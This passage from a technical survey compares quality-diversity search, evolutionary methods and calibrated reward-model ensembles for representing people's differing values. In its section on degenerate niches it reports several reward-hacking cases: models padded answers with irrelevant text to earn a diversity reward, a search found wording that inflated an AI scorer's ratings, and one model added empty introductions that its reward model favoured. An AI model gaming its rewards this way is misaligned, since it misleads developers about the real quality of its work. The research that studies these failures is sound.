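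The evolving tasks may be more useful for value disagreement than the evolving models. Researchers could search for prompts and responses on which the current reward models disagree, then ask people to judge them. This could supply the value-revealing comparisons that ordinary preference datasets lack. AC/DC's checks would need changing, since no program can look up the right answer to a conflict of values. The rule against unsolved tasks would also be harmful. It would discard comparisons where no current model predicts how a minority will choose, and those comparisons show that the models don't cover that minority.

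### EGGROLL-IPO: many people, one model

In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues use evolution for the opposite aim, to fit one shared model to the preferences of many people. They object that AI companies align models to documents the companies write themselves, and propose that the public contribute computing power and preferences directly. Ordinary training makes this difficult because the participating computers must exchange large amounts of data.

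Their method builds on EGGROLL, an evolutionary algorithm by Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025). Each participant's computer makes a small random low-rank change to the shared model and rates the result with a single number. The algorithm then averages the changes, giving more weight to those with better ratings, and applies the average to the shared model. It discards the altered copies instead of keeping them in an archive.

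Low-rank changes lose little compared with changing every weight independently. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, under a simplified model of the objective, even rank-one changes add only 0.098% to the sampling variance for matrices 4,096 wide. They also halved the number of evaluations per random change and tested their version on models with up to 14 billion weights.

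The remaining choice is how to turn conflicting preferences into ratings. Suppose 55% of people rank a long answer first, a short one second and a refusal last, while the other 45% rank the short answer first, the refusal second and the long answer last.

| Response | Wins against long | Wins against short | Wins against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Short | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
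| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Borda scoring gives a response one point for every comparison it wins and subtracts one for every comparison it loses. Under this rule, the short answer scores highest, even though a majority prefers the long answer to each of the others, which makes the long answer the Condorcet winner. The Borda result also depends on including the refusal, which hardly anyone would choose. Without it, the long answer would win.

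Lamerton and colleagues aim for a maximal lottery instead, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) had proposed for language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines it through a contest between two sets of response probabilities, in which one response is drawn from each and the two are compared by the population's preferences. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which a response that two thirds of voters prefer gets a probability of 1. When a third option creates a cycle, with each response beating one rival and losing to the other, all three get a probability of one third.

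The training loss that leads there is Online IPO, a version of identity preference optimisation that compares responses with what the model currently produces. The comparisons must be online because, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves, IPO can fail to rank the Condorcet winner first if the responses come from any fixed distribution. In the example, the model mostly gives short answers at first, and the long answer wins 55% of comparisons, so long answers become more common. Once they dominate, the short answer wins only 45% of its comparisons and can't take over again. In three controlled experiments, Lamerton and colleagues found that Online IPO worked better than rating each win +1 and each loss −1.

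A maximal lottery is a reasonable way to make one decision for everyone, but it does not cover disagreement. It mixes responses when majorities form a cycle, not whenever a minority disagrees. In the example, the 45% who rank the long answer last would get it every time. In the original 70/30 split, the minority would never get a short answer.

The same ratings could support the other aim if the system recorded who gave them. In the worked example, averaging everyone's ratings moves the model in a direction that is 70% group A's and 30% group B's. Averaging each group's ratings separately would give two directions and therefore two models, although group B's would be noisier because it would be based on fewer ratings.

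## Niches that hold useless or spurious models

Nobody has checked how many of the adapters in EvoPref's archives a person would choose. A niche is degenerate if it is filled but its occupant represents no real person's values or is too poor to use. This can happen for at least six reasons, which need different tests:

| Cause | Why the search keeps the model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance | Nothing better can enter its cell | Compare it with guessing and with a pooled model, on choices by the cell's own annotators |
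| Inflated score | Luck or a flaw in the scorer helped it | Measure it on new comparisons, and have people rate its output |
| Annotator error | It predicts people's mistakes | Have people repeat their comparisons |
| Length or style | The descriptor mistakes these for values | Use test pairs matched for length and style |
| Near-duplication | A cell boundary separates it from its twin | Remove it and see whether anyone loses their match |
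| Extreme views | The search values every cell equally | Count the people who would choose it |

### Cells for poor performers

When a descriptor measures quality, bad solutions get their own cells. This is why MAP-Elites kept networks that failed on both odd and even digits. EvoPref's grid has the same weakness because its axes are quality scores.

Archives without a grid can have the same problem. Some accept any solution far enough from those already stored. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) points out that if the required distance is too small, new solutions don't have to compete and poor ones get in.

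Poor models also raise the reported QD score. Forty reward models that guess at random, each with an accuracy of 0.5, add 20 points, as much as 25 models with an accuracy of 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 from every accuracy would reduce the random models' contribution to zero.

A researcher can find the guessers by testing each model on 100 held-out choices by its cell's annotators. A guesser gets 59 or more right about 4% of the time, so in an archive of 100 guessers, about four would pass a threshold of 59. With a threshold of 67, the chance that any of them would pass is about 4%.

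### Lucky occupants

A small test sample will overrate some models, and MAP-Elites never questions a stored score. Suppose the occupant of a cell predicts 80% of its group's choices and scored exactly 80 on 100 comparisons. Twenty challengers arrive, each with a true accuracy of 75%, and the search tests each on 100 fresh comparisons. Each has about a 10% chance of scoring 81 or more, so the chance that at least one displaces the better model is

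1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

The best of the twenty will typically score about 83. If the search later finds another model with a true accuracy of 80%, that model must score at least 84 to replace it in the cell, and has about a one in five chance of doing so. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes how this escalates until only increasingly lucky solutions can displace an occupant.

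Errors in the descriptor can eliminate a whole type of solution. Flageat, Huber and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks on four legs, which a faulty sensor records as three. It is faster than any robot that really walks on three legs, so none of them can replace it in the three-legged cell. Similarly, if the quality score were pooled accuracy, a majority's reward model mistakenly placed in a minority's cell would keep out every model that belonged there.

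Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, used four simulated robots to measure how much noisy evaluation distorts an archive. They retested each solution in an archive 512 times, then used the median results to place the solutions in an empty grid, called a corrected archive. MAP-Elites overstated its QD score more than any other method they compared. On a two-legged walker, its corrected archive was worse than one filled with randomly generated solutions. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing near-copies of its solutions until one scores well by chance. They also cite evidence that it favours solutions with erratic behaviour, which survive more easily because they land in several cells.

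The simplest remedy is to test every solution many times. The survey *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) suggests 100 times as an example. But this takes a lot of computation, and Flageat and Cully found that it seemed to limit exploration by rejecting unreliable solutions that could have led to better ones.

Flageat and colleagues spend a quarter of each generation's tests on solutions already in the archive. These solutions leave the archive and have to re-enter based on all their results so far. Each cell also keeps up to eight candidates, so a runner-up can take over if the leader was overrated. This method at least matched the best alternative on every task, and it beat all the alternatives on the "ant" robot. Adding it to an existing algorithm improved the results on three robots without extra tests.

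Another option is to repair the archive after the search. In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) make many small variations of each solution. They rank variations that land in the intended cell above those that miss it, and move the solution towards the higher-ranked ones. They then fill the empty cells using neighbouring solutions. This improved quality and coverage by at least 50%, but Flageat and colleagues note that it takes about ten times as many tests as other methods.

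Retesting is harder with reward models than with robots. A reward model gives the same scores every time it runs on the same stored comparisons, so a useful retest needs new comparisons. A group with 500 comparisons can supply only five separate batches of 100.

### Outputs that fool the scorer

Retesting doesn't correct an automatic scorer that makes the same mistake every time. A human study in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* exposed this problem. The search had evolved opinion pieces and short stories, and a language model had scored their quality. Six of the paper's authors and their colleagues rated five texts from each of 28 experiments on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. Two people rated each text, for a total of 280 ratings.

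Texts with higher AI scores generally received higher human ratings, but not when the AI scores were between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that the search had found wording that raised the AI's score without making the text better. This is especially harmful in a quality-diversity search because each cell keeps its highest-scoring text, so the archive fills with texts from the range where a higher score no longer predicts a higher human rating.

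Human ratings also showed much less benefit from the search than the AI scores did. QDAIF's AI-based QD score was significantly higher than every alternative's on all the tasks. Based on human ratings, its QD score was 0.772, compared with 0.767 for repeatedly sampling from one fixed prompt, and the fixed prompt's texts had a higher average rating (4.13 against 3.90). These averages cover too few texts (15 per method) to establish which method was better. In another test, replacing a 13-billion-parameter text generator with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average human rating from 3.43 to 4.03 but lowered the AI-based QD score.

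A cruder scorer was more likely to give high scores to poor texts. In one version, the quality score was the similarity between a text's embedding and the embedding of a short description of the task. The highest-scoring texts closely resembled the description, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". Across four variants of the search, texts evolved with this scorer had an average human rating of 1.9, compared with 3.2 for those evolved with the language model.

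### Models of people's mistakes

Human choices contain errors too. A linear head with 2,048 weights can usually fit all of one person's 20 comparisons, including any that the person got wrong by accident. A model that fits these errors will be less accurate on new comparisons, because accidental errors don't follow a pattern.

Repeated comparisons give a sharper test. Suppose people follow their settled preference 80% of the time, roughly the rate implied by the three-day repeat test. If they answer every comparison twice and researchers keep only the consistent answers, the share that matches the settled preference is

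0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%.

A model that has learned the preference should therefore improve from 80% to 94% on these answers, while one that has learned the mistakes should fall from 20% to 6%. Similarly, in the QDAIF study, the AI's labels for a text's sentiment, genre or ending matched an individual reader's 73% of the time, but 82% of the time when two readers agreed with each other.

Repeating comparisons doesn't expose careless habits. An annotator who always picks the longer response without reading it will be consistent, and a model that learns this habit will predict the annotator's future choices. Researchers can detect the habit with comparisons in which the longer response is plainly worse, for example because it repeats a paragraph.

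### Length and style in place of values

A reward model that scores responses only by length can also end up in a cell meant for a value. Suppose a descriptor measures support for tradition with 100 pairs of responses, and the traditional response is longer in 80 of them. A model that always scores the longer response higher will rank the traditional one higher in 80% of pairs, so it will appear to support tradition. To detect such a model, a researcher can write each pair in two versions, one with the traditional response longer and one with it shorter. The length model's rate across both versions will drop to 50%, while a model that favours tradition should have about the same rate in each version.

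Training that rewards variety can produce such superficial differences. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for responses whose embeddings differed from each other. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which increased the second reward without losing the first. For example, after correctly working out how many coins a girl had, it went on to a multiple-choice question about powers of five.

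The researchers tried multiplying the diversity reward by the response's similarity to the prompt. The model then appended text that looked related to the prompt. For example, after adding up the length of Bobby's lunch breaks, it made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The behaviour stopped when a reward model scored the whole response instead of only the final answer. In an archive of policies, the same behaviour could fill many cells with versions of one policy that differ only in their padding. A researcher could check for this by deleting everything after the answer and measuring the descriptor again.

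*Forty Shades of Blue* tries to prevent such tricks during training. It trains one language model to answer differently when its instructions say it is role 1, role 2 and so on, up to role 6. Each response earns

quality reward + gate × distance to the most similar of the other five responses − penalties.

The gate is 1 if the response's quality score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor response earns nothing for being different. The penalties cover excessive length, switching language, and formatting problems such as mentioning the role. The threshold depends on the prompt. The researchers score five responses from the original model and calculate

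threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

If the lowest, average and highest scores are 2, 4 and 6, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.

The title comes from a test in which the trained model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 responses, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. On open-ended prompts held out from training, the average distance between responses rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Average accuracy on seven general tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%.

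The gate was important. Training only for diversity gave the most varied responses, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it answered in its different roles. Adding quality and diversity together without a gate either increased diversity modestly or, when diversity had more weight, reduced accuracy in those roles. Without the language penalty, some models started mixing languages.

Even with these safeguards, greater variety sometimes came with worse responses. These are the results on NoveltyBench, a test that asks for several different answers to the same prompt:

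| Model | Diversity before and after | Quality before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 → 0.39 | 4.80 → 6.17 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.41 → 0.52 | 4.14 → 2.70 |

GLM-4-9B had learned to add empty introductions such as "As a model...", because the reward model that scored quality tends to favour long responses. Removing the introductions raised GLM-4-9B's quality score to 3.30, but this recovered only about two fifths of the loss.

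A single reward model determines which responses can earn the diversity reward, so the gate can also exclude a minority, as a minimum standard written by the majority would.

### Near-duplicates

Some diversity measures can give a higher score to a set with near-duplicates than to an evenly spread one. Suppose four reward models lie on one value axis that runs from 0 to 1. If two are at 0 and two at 1, the average distance between pairs is 0.67. If they are evenly spaced at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, it is 0.56. A search that maximises average distance would therefore choose two pairs of near-duplicates and leave the middle of the axis empty.

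Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit and sampled it 100 times. With no diversity reward, it recommended Tokyo 97 times. With a reward for average distance, it recommended four cities, but New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the recommendations. The researchers' own measure treats each response's embedding as an arrow and calculates the volume that the arrows span, which is close to zero if any two arrows nearly coincide. When rewarded for this volume, the model recommended 11 cities, though the top three still made up 86 of the 100 recommendations.

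A MAP-Elites grid prevents duplicates within a cell but not across neighbouring cells. Two reward models that favour tradition on 59% and 61% of test pairs can occupy different cells even if they make almost all the same choices. A researcher can find redundant models by removing them one at a time and recalculating annotator coverage after each removal. A model is unnecessary if no annotator loses their match when it is removed. Removing both near-duplicates at once would hide the redundancy, because annotators who relied on either one would lose their match.

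### Extreme members

The QD score counts every cell equally, even though few people hold extreme combinations of views. Suppose people's positions on each of two independent axes follow a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points. On a ten-by-ten grid, 36 cells lie along the edge, but only about 1.5% of people belong in them. If a search filled the grid, more than a third of the models in its archive would be for those people.

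The edge models may not suit even the people nearest to them. A researcher can check by showing those people the responses ranked highest by the extreme model and by a more moderate neighbour, without saying which model chose which. If they usually prefer the neighbour's choices, the extreme model is probably an artefact of the grid.

A reward model that nobody in a sample prefers may still have supporters. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen people prefers it, up to 0.3% of the population still might, at the 95% confidence level. In a service with a billion users, that would be up to three million people. Deleting extreme models could therefore leave small minorities unrepresented, and developers should distinguish between a cell with few supporters and one where a large sample has found none.

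### Whether the niches exist at all

Passing these tests would matter little if good answers to moral questions were all similar. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) expected moral reasoning to benefit from training that preserves varied answers, but their experiments in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* did not support this.

The researchers used MoReBench, a test with one part on everyday dilemmas and another on reasoning within a given moral theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. Each question has a human-written rubric, with positive weights for things a good answer should do and negative weights for things it should avoid. The reward is the weighted share of positive items that the answer satisfies minus the weighted share of negative items that it triggers. GPT-5 normally judges each item, but using it throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers trained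 a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to imitate it. The small judge's verdicts matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on the dilemmas and 69% on the theories.

They compared four methods that maximise reward with FlowRL, which makes each response's probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β controls how strongly reward matters. Responses with equal rewards should then stay equally likely. The table gives the average score of eight responses per question:

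| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B | Dilemmas, Llama3.1-8B | Theories, Qwen2.5-7B | Theories, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| FlowRL (preserves diversity) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

DAPO, a reward-maximising method, did best in every column. FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO throughout, so whether it outperforms reward maximisation depends on which method it is compared with. DAPO's lead may come from its other training improvements. Eight copies of one good answer would also score as well as eight different good answers, so the measure doesn't capture diversity.

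To see how varied the best answers were, the researchers also mapped 500 high-scoring responses to each of six moral and mathematical examples by the similarity of their embeddings. The mathematical solutions formed several clusters, while the moral answers formed one. In a separate example, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Six responses from three training methods all listed the considerations, weighed two options, and recommended an honest but constructive review along with a private message to the brand.

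The maps are weak evidence that people would agree, because there are only six examples and the embeddings may group responses more by topic than by verdict. Two answers that reach opposite conclusions about the blogger could therefore lie close together.

A stronger objection is that the rubric itself may have removed the disagreement. An invented rubric might give three points for protecting readers' trust and three for protecting the blogger's career. A harsh review earns only the trust points and a glowing one only the career points, so each gets a reward of 0.5. The compromise earns both and gets a reward of 1. With β = 10, even FlowRL's target distribution would make the compromise e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as either one-sided review. Some people would put honesty first and others the career, but a rubric that adds up everyone's considerations gives neither side's answer the top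 score.

*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes the same comparison on MoReBench but draws a narrower conclusion. It states that the results "do not imply that diversity is unimportant in alignment" and that the need for diversity-preserving training depends on the rewards the evaluator creates. The five-country survey supports this reading, since people with different values chose differently when the responses offered expressed different values.

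Researchers could test whether an archive's niches reflect real differences between people by shuffling the annotators. For each pair of responses, they would keep the votes but reassign them at random among the people who judged that pair. The vote shares would stay the same, but any consistent pattern in one person's choices would disappear. If they reran the search on the shuffled data and the new archive covered the shuffled annotators as well as the original covered the real ones, the niches would not be evidence of lasting differences in values. The test needs several people to judge each pair, so Community Alignment would suit it better than PRISM.

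## Comparison with reward model ensembles

Developers can also train several reward models without evolution and combine their scores. Such an ensemble is usually meant to cancel out the mistakes of individual models. Developers who want a population to cover people's values need to keep the scores separate, because combining them would erase the differences between groups.

Suppose one reward model suits group A and another suits group B. The first gives a long answer 2 points and the second gives it −2, while both give a bland answer 0. Both answers average 0. A cautious developer might subtract the standard deviation of the scores from their average, a rule that Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Helping or Herding?*. The long answer then gets −2 and the bland one 0. The rule makes sense if the scores are two estimates of the same quantity, but if they reflect different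 values, it penalises every response that people disagree about.

### Why new seeds rarely give new values

Members of an ordinary ensemble often differ only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. They all train on the same comparisons, so in the 70/30 example every member learns to score the long answer higher. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a low-compute version with ten scoring heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter model. The heads have 20,480 trainable weights in total, or 2,048 each, which suggests they are linear. For a linear head, Bradley-Terry training with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. All ten heads would reach it if they trained for long enough, so any differences between them would reflect unfinished training.

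Giving each ensemble member a different random sample of the comparisons changes little. If 1,000 people judged the two answers and 70% preferred the long one, that share would typically vary by about 1.4 percentage points in a resample, so a resample that favours the short answer is practically impossible. With only 20 judgments, it would happen about 2% of the time. Even then, the reversal would be due to chance and affect only that question, so the member would not be more likely to share group B's other preferences.

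Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much random seeds affect reward models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size performed alike on ordinary test data. At the largest size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. Different seeds therefore produce disagreement, mainly on responses unlike the training data, but nothing in the training ties that disagreement to a group of people.

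Averaging reduced errors. On the Reddit task, a larger reward model was used to compare the selected responses with the original policy's responses. It scored the selected responses higher 90% of the time when they were chosen by averaging five pretraining seeds, 87.3% of the time with five fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. However, all the ensemble members shared some mistakes. When the researchers trained a chatbot on the average score, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about ensembles in 2023, but their experiments used synthetic labels instead of human judgments.

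### How much correlated members are worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how shared mistakes limit an ensemble. Suppose J members have errors of equal size, with an average correlation of ρ. Averaging their scores then reduces error only as much as this number of independent members would:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

An ensemble of eight members with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 has an effective size of 8/4.5, or about 1.8. With a thousand members, the effective size would be just under 2, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive.

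Shared error matters more when a developer searches for high-scoring responses, because the search favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab assume that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve. If the ensemble picks the best of K responses, its score then overstates the chosen response's quality by an average of at most

√(2v ln K),

where v is the variance of the averaged error. This leaves out any amount that the ensemble adds to every response to the same prompt. For 32 responses, the limit is 2.6 standard deviations of one member's error for a single model, 2.0 for eight members with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.9 for any number of such members.

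Measured correlations are close to this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges. The best judge alone was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the majority vote. Using judges from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors. In a separate test of logical relations between sentences, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from two companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

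Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models from three families counted as about 1.5 independent models. That estimate may be too low because they used another reward model as the standard of quality, and they prove that random noise in the standard cannot be distinguished from an error that all members of an ensemble share.

Low correlation between reward models' errors wouldn't establish that the models represent different values either. These calculations count every departure from one standard as an error, and models that guessed independently at random would also have uncorrelated errors.

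### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the members' scores alone. They write member j's score for a response as

r_j = q + b_j + e_j,

where q is the response's true quality, b_j is an amount the member adds to every response to that prompt, and e_j is its error on this response. Take any function h of the response whose average is zero. Replace q with q + h, and every e_j with e_j − h. The h terms cancel, so every score stays the same, although the true quality and the errors have both changed.

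Suppose all eight members of an ensemble give long answers an extra point. Long answers may be a point better, or every member may overrate them by a point. Both cases produce the same scores, so no calculation from the scores can distinguish them. Measuring how much the members disagree doesn't help, because subtracting one member's score from another's cancels any error they share.

A quality-diversity archive has the same limit. Differences between its reward models don't reveal which views all of them lack. Finding those views requires choices from the people who hold them.

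### Ensembles that match the spread of opinion

Some researchers build ensembles to match the whole spread of human judgments. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) combines text classifiers to predict what share of annotators would call a text abusive, hateful or offensive. The method learns a weight for each classifier and includes a term that either rewards or penalises disagreement between them. Whether rewarding or penalising disagreement worked better depended on the dataset and on how the researchers combined the classifiers' errors.

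They also compared training each ensemble member on a single annotator's labels with training it on a randomly chosen annotator's label for each text. On a dataset with 670 annotators, the single-annotator version fitted the label shares worse because each annotator had labelled too few texts. Its cross-entropy was 0.65, against 0.51 for the other version (lower is better). On two datasets with six and eight annotators, the single-annotator version had the smallest average gap between predicted and actual shares, though its cross-entropy was still worse.

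An ensemble member trained on labels from randomly chosen annotators imitates a different person on each text, so it doesn't represent any one person's values. A set of these members can still closely match the share of annotators who chose each label.

### What the theorems on pairwise calibration guarantee

The strongest alternative to quality-diversity search is the pairwise-calibrated ensemble of Halpern and colleagues, in which the members' weighted votes match the share of people who prefer each response in a pair. If each person ranks the responses consistently, a perfectly calibrated ensemble exists, and for m responses it needs at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members, or 46 for ten responses. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that finding such an ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exact vote shares for every pair of responses, so no efficient algorithm can solve every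 case unless P = NP.

The proof uses the fact that some vote shares are impossible. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. One person's ranking can satisfy at most two of these three preferences, so the shares can't add up to more than 200%. These add up to 210%, so no group of people with consistent rankings could have produced them. Checking whether vote shares are possible is easy for three responses, but for many it is at least as hard as the NP-hard problem of ordering items to contradict as few pairwise results as possible. An efficient way to find perfect sets would also make this check efficient.

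Approximate calibration needs few members. Pick k people at random and give each an equally weighted reward model that matches them exactly. If a share p* of the population prefers one response to another, the expected squared error on that pair is

p*(1 − p*)/k ≤ 1/(4k).

A set of 1/(4ε) members, rounded up, is therefore enough to keep the error at or below ε, however large the population is. For ε = 0.01, that is 25 members. The proof shows that such a set exists but not how to build it, because nobody can observe people's complete reward functions.

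Small groups have little effect on this error. A random sample of 25 people has a 28% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Even on comparisons where that group disagrees with everyone else, leaving it out adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the error.

Another theorem limits how far a set's error on new comparisons can differ from its error on the training data, apart from the constant noise from having few annotators. The limit is very loose, since guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 for eight linear heads with 2,048 weights each would take almost six billion comparisons. A single model's error on a 70/30 split is only 0.09, so held-out tests are much more informative than this guarantee.

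### Removing extreme members

A calibrated set could include reward models that almost everyone would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the most extreme ones at a limited cost. Let Φ(r) be the probability that reward model r disagrees with a random person on a random comparison, and Φ_min the lowest value any reward model can achieve. For a set with calibration error ε and any β of at least 2, a member is an outlier if

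Φ(r) > β·Φ_min + (β + 1)√ε.

Outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. Removing them raises the error to at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

Suppose the best reward model disagrees with people 5% of the time, ε is 0.0004 and β is 11. A member is then an outlier if it disagrees with people more than 79% of the time. Outliers hold at most 10% of the weight, and the error after removing them is at most 0.0144.

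The theorem is less useful when people are more divided. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators take the majority side, so any reward model disagrees with annotators between 37% and 63% of the time. The threshold for an outlier is at least 2 × 37%, or 74%, which no reward model can reach.

The removal procedure can also delete a minority's only reward model. It ranks members by how far they depart from the set's overall vote, so it can't distinguish a rare view from an unreasonable one. It then removes the most distant members, up to 1/(β − 1) of the weight. Suppose the perpendicular groups A and B from the earlier example make up 95% and 5% of people, and the set contains one perfect head for each group, weighted 0.95 and 0.05. With β = 11, the procedure can remove 10% of the weight, so it deletes the B head. The calibration error rises only from 0 to 0.00125, but everyone in group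 B loses the head that matched them.

### Training each member on the remaining error

Because finding a perfect set is so hard, Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one step by step:

1. Train a reward model to predict the vote shares.
2. For each comparison, subtract the set's weighted vote p̂ from the people's share p. The difference is the remaining error, or residual.
3. Train another reward model to minimise the average of (p − p̂ − σ(r(y1) − r(y2)))².
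4. Add it to the set and adjust all the weights to fit the vote shares as closely as possible.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of members or when the error on validation data stops falling.

In the 70/30 example, the first model ranks the long answer higher, so p̂ = 1 and the residual is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The function σ can't go below 0, so the second model fits this residual as closely as it can by scoring the short answer far above the long one. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then bring the error to zero, as before.

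An ordinary ensemble of eight seeds would still have an error of 0.09, because all eight rank the long answer first. A quality-diversity archive with one model for each side would have an error of (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 if both had equal weight. Fitting the weights to the votes would reduce that error to zero too.

The published formula has a problem with comparisons on which everyone agrees. Suppose everyone prefers y1 and the set already gives it 100% of the vote. The residual is 0, and fitting σ to 0 trains the new model to rank y1 below y2. A better target would be the vote that a new member with weight α must cast to make the total correct:

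target = (p − (1 − α)p̂) / α.

With α = 0.3, this is 0 for the 70/30 comparison and 1 for the unanimous one, as it should be. Halpern and colleagues mention residuals above 1, but p − p̂ cannot exceed 1, so their code may use a rescaled target like this one.

### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from versions of Llama-3-8B:

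| Dataset | Comparisons | Average number of judges | Average share on the majority side |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 people | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% |

On every dataset, sets of only two to four members had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single deterministic model could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six members. On MultiPref, beating the single model is weak evidence that a set has learned how opinion divides, because three members choosing at random could do it too. It would take about 25 random members on HelpSteer2, and no number would be enough on the other two datasets, so the sets must have learned something about how opinion divides on those two. However, PersonalLLM's votes came from reward models, so its result doesn't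 show that the method can represent people.

The researchers also tested whether the members were distinct. The starting model wrote 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts, and every member ranked them. The researchers compared these rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of response pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones, and a value of 0.5 means two members agree on 75% of pairs. The rankings differed within every set and were most alike on the Reddit data. But random rankings would differ even more, so this test can't show that any member matches a person.

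The members' highest-scoring responses suggest that they differ more in style than in values. For the prompt "Is the bible based upon facts?", the first five members' top answers varied in length and emphasis but stayed neutral. For a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth members had the same top answer. Halpern and colleagues describe the top answers as differing in tone, emphasis and proposed actions without contradicting each other. However, they picked these prompts by hand, and the candidate answers came from one starting model, which may not have produced sharply opposed ones. The training data probably contributed too, since length and formatting account for much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

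### Pairwise calibration and quality-diversity search

Nobody appears to have compared pairwise-calibrated ensembles with quality-diversity search on the same data. Their main differences are:

| | Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Quality-diversity search over reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Several votes on each comparison, without identities | A descriptor, and identities to score each model by its own annotators |
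| Members | At most 25 for an error of 0.01, and eight in the experiments | One per filled cell, which can mean hundreds |
| Compute | One fine-tuning run per member | Little for linear heads, a great deal for adapters |
| Guarantees | A small calibrated set exists | No comparable guarantee of matching people |
| Small minorities | Leaving them out adds little error | They can keep a cell if the descriptor separates them |

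Calibration is the better choice when a dataset records only vote shares. It needs no descriptor, so nobody has to decide in advance which values matter. It also takes less computing time than evolving adapters. Sun and colleagues measured 4,755 seconds for one adapter on 10,000 samples, and eight runs at that rate would take about 11 hours.

Quality-diversity search works better than an ensemble for small groups, provided that the data identifies annotators. The search weights every cell equally, so filling a cell for 1% of people counts as much as filling one for 50%. A calibrated ensemble, on the other hand, gains nothing by giving weight to combinations of values that nobody holds.

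How well the finished set serves people also depends on how a developer uses it. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing people several answers, letting each person choose a policy, or drawing a policy at random in proportion to its weight. In the 70/30 example, a random draw would give people their preferred answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while always giving the majority's answer would satisfy 70% of them. Letting people choose could satisfy everyone, but only if the set's members match real people, and a developer can't tell that from vote shares alone.

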